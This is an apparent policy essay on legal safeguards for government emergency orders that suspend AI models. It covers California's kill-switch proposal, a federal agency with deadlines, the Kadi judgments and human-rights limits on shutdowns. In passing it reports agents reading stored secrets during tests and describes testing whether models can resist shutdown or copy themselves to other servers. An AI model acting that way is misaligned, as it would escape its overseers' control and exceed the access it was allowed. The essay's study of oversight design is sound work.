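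Improper motives are hard to prove. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and Rasser expects some people to call the June order retaliation. He is more troubled that the order began with a private report to a cabinet secretary from Amazon, a competitor, and that no independent body validated the claim. His argument does not depend on whether the order was retaliation. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, so a purely commercial motive is doubtful.

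A reviewer can compare cases rather than guess at officials' motives. If two companies' models have the same flaw and only one company receives an order, officials should have to explain why. RUSI warns that without a shared standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and that a company already labelled a risk has little leverage to refuse.

Some observers think this power has already become normal in the United States. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that becomes inconvenient, according to the South African technology site TechCentral. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the status quo as a standing government veto over which models reach the market. One worldwide suspension is weak evidence for that, though the Commerce Department reserved the right to repeat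 it. RUSI calls the wider process *securitisation*, in which officials present an issue as an existential threat and move decisions about it to a small circle outside ordinary politics.

Requiring regular renewal of an emergency power is a weak safeguard if those who hold the power also decide whether to renew it. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A different institution should decide whether an AI authority keeps its powers, using a public record of every order that includes its duration, its cost and the reviewer's verdict.

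Notifying affected organizations is easy. A hospital that learns within minutes which service has stopped, and for how long, can switch to paper or another supplier. Compensation is harder to design. It makes an authority take account of losses that would otherwise fall on others, but an official whose agency might have to pay $150 million for a mistake could wait too long to act. A common fund, paid for by member states and large operators, would make officials less afraid to act. Publishing each payment would keep some pressure on the agency to avoid mistakes.

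### California's emergency power

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's government published in November 2026, proposes giving the state the power to halt an AI model. The state would need compelling evidence and could act only if the developer could not or would not. An order would take effect immediately, UA.News reports, but the developer could challenge it and ask a judge for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind a shutdown once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

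Filing a challenge would not by itself suspend the order while the court considered the case, according to Al Bayan. This removes the incentive to sue just to gain time.

Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes several layers of intervention within what the governor's office calls a kill switch. Developers and cloud companies would prepare ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. According to its report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

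In the Dublin case, California would probably never use this power, because the operator suspended the hijacked account itself. That restraint is a strength of the proposal. The power would work best against a company that understands the danger but refuses to act.

The proposal works less well when an incident moves fast, because officials must give a company some time before they can establish that it will not act. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets in the hours before staff began to stop the tests. The company was not refusing to act, and state officials would not have known about the incident. Even for an imminent catastrophe, the proposed reporting deadline is 24 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists another recommendation that would have helped more in those hours, which is to require developers of large systems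 to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The state could also set a time after which inaction counts as refusal.

Secret evidence is a harder problem. A judge cannot decide whether evidence is compelling without reading it, and much of what anyone knows about a foreign group's use of a model comes from intelligence agencies. The developer might be able to refute a mistaken claim within an hour, but only if it knows what the claim is. The safeguards that UA.News lists include no procedure for handling secret evidence. California would at least have some evidence of its own in the licensed testers' findings, which officials could show to a judge and the developer without asking the federal government.

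The testers would have to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The report therefore suggests that state officials could assign the auditors, whose licences the state could revoke.

Officials must rescind an order once the danger is judged to have passed. Since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, they could keep an order in force for months without breaking that rule. Each order should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps seven days, so that the state has to justify each extension.

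California defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. If legislators keep that definition, the emergency power will stay out of everyday disputes, but an attack on one hospital group might not qualify.

The report would also let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Because a cap is a lasting restriction on research, it needs its own procedure. Without one, officials may be tempted to impose it through a series of emergency orders.

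Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the week the report came out, and CalMatters notes that Governor Gavin Newsom is widely expected to run for president. Neither fact is evidence of bad faith, but the same state government could soon be suing a company while holding the power to shut off its products. That is a good reason to have someone outside that government conduct the investigation after each order.

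None of this is law yet. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office. A legislative expert told KALW that he expected the new legislature to take up AI in January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability and*, 2026). Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could begin preparing.

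### A federal agency with deadlines

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency with an emergency power. If a threat was credible and acute, the agency could open a 72-hour review, followed by a temporary order and independent validation. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

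Rasser argues that three days would be enough to judge a frontier model because the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before release. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But the center has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

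He also tries to protect the agency from *capture*, in which the companies or politicians it should restrain come to control it. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms and could not move straight to industry jobs. Congress would fund the agency from taxes instead of company fees and have to reauthorise it periodically. Several accredited evaluators would compete, and the agency would have to publish unclassified findings.

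The validation and the choice of milder remedies might have shortened the 18-day Fable 5 suspension, though the 30-day deadline would not have. An agency that had already tested the model could have compared the Amazon report with its own results by 15 June and perhaps ordered only a repair and closer monitoring.

Rasser's timetable has the opposite weakness to California's, because it can be too slow. His temporary order comes after a review of up to three days, which is fast enough for a reported flaw in a model but not for an agent that is already attacking a hospital. The agency would therefore need the power to impose a small, reversible restriction at the start of the review.

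Rasser thinks a clear statute would also be safer in court. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, argues that the government had no authority to issue it. The company cites the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from a law on emergency economic powers. It also invokes the *major questions doctrine*, under which American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

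Anthropic has likewise called for a transparent process set out in statute. According to TechCentral, it said that its negotiations with the government in June had no rules, protocol or playbook. That same month, Amodei proposed a federal agency with the power to block releases. It is unusual for a company to ask for a stronger regulator just after losing two products to the government. But Anthropic stands to gain, since a large company can afford demanding reviews that might exclude a smaller competitor. That does not make the proposal wrong, but the agency should not let the leading companies write its tests.

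A new agency would not automatically stop officials from using their existing powers. TechCentral makes this point about the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed, which would leave Washington's export controls intact. Congress would have to bar officials from using export controls to suspend a model that people use over the internet. Otherwise, an official who disliked the new agency's deadlines could bypass them by sending another letter under the export controls.

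Other countries would still depend on an American decision. Rasser proposes that allies recognise each other's evaluations, starting with a network of ten governments that includes Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Every government involved in the Dublin case would belong to this network, but sharing test results would not give any of them the right to appeal against an American order.

### Why some emergency powers stay

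International organisations have also expanded their powers in emergencies. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined six cases at the UN Security Council, the WHO and the European Union in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). Some organisations made their new powers permanent, which he calls a *ratchet*. Others met a backlash that reversed or limited the powers, which he calls a *rollback*.

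Kreuder-Sonnen compared three explanations for why an organisation's emergency powers survive or shrink: the design of its rules, the power of the states on each side, and the success of arguments about proportionality. A measure is proportionate if it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary, and imposes no greater burden than the danger justifies. He found that powers tended to survive when supporters could persuade others that the powers met this standard, and to shrink when critics won the argument. The other two explanations fitted the cases less well.

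During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned travellers away from affected areas and publicly criticised China's secrecy, although its members had given it no clear authority to do so. The outbreak ended within months, after about 800 deaths, and in 2005 governments wrote much of what the WHO had done into the International Health Regulations.

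In 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared. It kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret while governments spent heavily on vaccines, and journalists found that some of the WHO's earlier advisers had financial ties to drug companies. The WHO now names the committee's members. It has also replaced its scale of pandemic phases, whose top level had activated some governments' vaccine contracts.

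Six cases cannot prove a general rule, and it is hard to judge who won an argument without being influenced by the outcome. But if Kreuder-Sonnen is right, critics need records of an order's benefits and harms to get a bad power removed, so a body that keeps those records secret makes its own powers harder to roll back.

A lasting expansion of emergency powers is not always overreach. Governments negotiated the 2005 International Health Regulations openly and included limits, such as consultation with the affected state. When officials instead repeat an exceptional measure until nobody objects, opponents have no such opportunity to negotiate limits.

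### The Kadi case

The Security Council's lists of suspected terrorists show how much an international body can order without review. In October 2001, a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. Kadi received no evidence and no hearing, and he could not appeal the committee's decision to any court. The EU carried out the freeze through its own regulation, so he challenged that regulation instead.

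A lower EU court dismissed Kadi's case in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to question a measure that came from the Security Council. On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court disagreed. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective review by a court and to property. The judges reviewed only the EU's regulation, not the UN listing. They kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

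The court accepted that nobody had to warn Kadi before the first freeze, since he could have moved the money, but he was entitled to the reasons when the freeze was imposed or as soon as possible afterwards. An AI authority could make the same argument for acting without warning, because an intruder who learns of an order in advance can move an agent to other machines.

The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. In its final judgment in July 2013, the court ruled that this was also inadequate. The authority has to prove that at least one of its reasons has a sufficiently solid basis in fact, and the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations it relied on. If security prevents the authority from showing the evidence to the person, judges can still read it. They then decide whether the secrecy is justified, whether the person can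 have a summary, and how much weight to give to evidence the person could not respond to.

California could adopt this procedure for secret evidence. It would still put the developer at a disadvantage, since a judge who has only a summary may miss a technical mistake that an engineer would notice. An independent technical expert with a security clearance could help the judge find such mistakes.

The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after eleven years and a review by an ombudsperson. The Council had created the ombudsperson's office in December 2009, after years of criticism of its lists. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the full Council.

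The Kadi case gives an AI oversight body a practical reason to accept review of its orders. Those orders would reach European operators through European law, and a European court could annul the measure implementing an order even if the underlying treaty was binding. A credible review process within the body would reduce that risk.

Most AI emergencies will be over before an ordinary court has reviewed the case. For example, Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5 only a week after Legion filed its lawsuit. If judges dismiss such a case because the order no longer exists, officials can issue many short orders without a court ever ruling on whether any of them was lawful. An emergency law should therefore require the reviewer to rule even after the order has ended.

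### Human rights tests for cutting communications

An order that cuts people's communications has to meet further tests. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information across borders. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that a restriction must also be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work.

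In a 2022 report, the UN human rights office called for internet shutdowns to have a basis in clear, public law, a legitimate aim, and limits on duration, area and affected services. A court or another independent body should approve a shutdown beforehand, and the authorities should tell the public in advance what they will cut and for how long. They should also offer redress. The report is advisory, but courts have enforced several of the same principles.

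In 2020 the court of the West African community ECOWAS ruled against Togo for cutting off the internet during protests in September 2017. The shutdown failed the test of legality, whatever the government's reasons, because Togo could not point to any law that allowed it. The judges awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs, roughly $3,400. A government that cuts off an AI system first and looks for a legal basis later would have the same problem.

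The European Court of Human Rights considered **proportionality** in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* in 2012. A Turkish court wanted to block one website that allegedly insulted Atatürk's memory. The telecommunications authority said it could do so only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted many people's pages. Yıldırım lost access to his own unrelated site. The European Court found a violation of his freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish judges had not checked whether a narrower measure was possible. American users of Fable 5 lost access in much the same way, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. An authority should find out which users or services an operator can separate before it issues an order.

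The Indian government cut communications in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court considered the length of the shutdown as part of the test of **necessity**. It held that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely, that they must publish their orders, and that a committee must review those orders every seven days. But the court did not restore service itself, and high-speed mobile internet returned across the region only in February 2021. Even a correct ruling can therefore leave people without high-speed mobile internet for another year if the court lets the authority decide how to comply.

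Suspending the Dublin agent would hardly affect anyone's freedom to communicate. It is less settled whether losing a chatbot interferes with the right to receive information. Closing a cloud region or a country's network links would clearly affect these rights, because banks, newspapers and families would lose connections. The UN human rights office demands that such measures be approved beforehand, which conflicts directly with an order that takes effect immediately.

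### Speed and review

The events of 2026 give those who put speed first a strong argument. An agent can use a stolen password within seconds, and in July the losses mounted while people were still discussing an alert. Every condition on an order gives a hesitant official another reason to wait. A narrow list of triggers also won't cover an incident that takes an unexpected form. An authority can compensate a company for an unnecessary suspension but cannot recover a model's weights once a criminal group has copied them.

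Review matters most to people outside the states that control the body. The governments with the most influence would have AI companies, intelligence agencies and trade disputes of their own, and could use an immediate order based on secret evidence to damage a foreign competitor. After a few such abuses, the body would learn about real attacks later than it does now, because it depends on companies to report incidents, and companies that expect political orders will report as little as they can. Their customers will also move to open-weight models, which the body cannot switch off.

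That last argument is the stronger one over several years, because a body that loses the operators' trust also acts more slowly. But it does not justify waiting for a judge during an attack. The usual compromise is to act first and review within days. In Britain, for example, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant alone, but it lapses unless an independent judicial commissioner approves it by the third working day.

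In another invented example, 40 per cent of emergency orders turn out to be justified. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the unjustified ones and never blocks a justified one. Review takes six hours if it comes before the measure, and a later review ends an unjustified measure after three days. Acting first prevents six hours of harm whenever the threat is real. In return, innocent people bear the cost of a measure for three days in cases where an earlier review would have stopped it. If a real attack does *h* of harm an hour that the measure would prevent, and the measure costs *c* a day, acting first is better when

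0.4 × 6 × *h* > 0.6 × 0.8 × 3 × *c*, or *h* > 0.6 × *c*.

| Measure | Cost per day | Preventable harm per hour above which acting first is better |
|---|---|---|
| Block one customer's agent | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Suspend a model for every customer | $50 million | $30 million |
| Close a cloud region | $600 million | $360 million |

In most serious attacks, it therefore makes sense to block a single agent before review. Few attacks would do enough damage in an hour to justify closing a region without prior review. Engineers would also need time to prepare the closure, and a panel could examine the order while they did. For the measures in between, the best investment is faster review. If on-call judges and technical experts could decide in one hour instead of six, acting before review would be better only when the preventable harm per hour exceeded 3.6 times the daily cost.

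Reviewing an emergency measure afterwards cannot undo every harm it causes. A patient may die because a hospital lost a diagnostic tool for three days, and a small company may lose customers who never return. A government that silences a news service until the day after an election has already achieved its aim. Inspectors who have seen a company's methods cannot forget them, and engineers who cut the power to a system lose the evidence in its working memory.

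Whether an order needs prior approval should depend on whether the authority can reverse the measure, as well as on how much harm it would do. An official on duty could block an agent's traffic, freeze a few virtual machines or lower a quota for up to 72 hours. A panel would have to approve anything that destroys evidence, exposes trade secrets or cuts off essential services. The rules could make one exception, for a listed event such as an ongoing theft of model weights, where waiting even an hour could make the order useless.

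The choice of panel members matters as much as their deadline. If the United States and China each appointed reviewers to protect their own companies, the panel would deadlock or trade favours. The body could instead draw three names by lot from a list of judges and engineers, excluding anyone from the operator's home state or a state with competing companies. If the list had 60 people spread across time zones, some would be awake when it was 2 am in Dublin.
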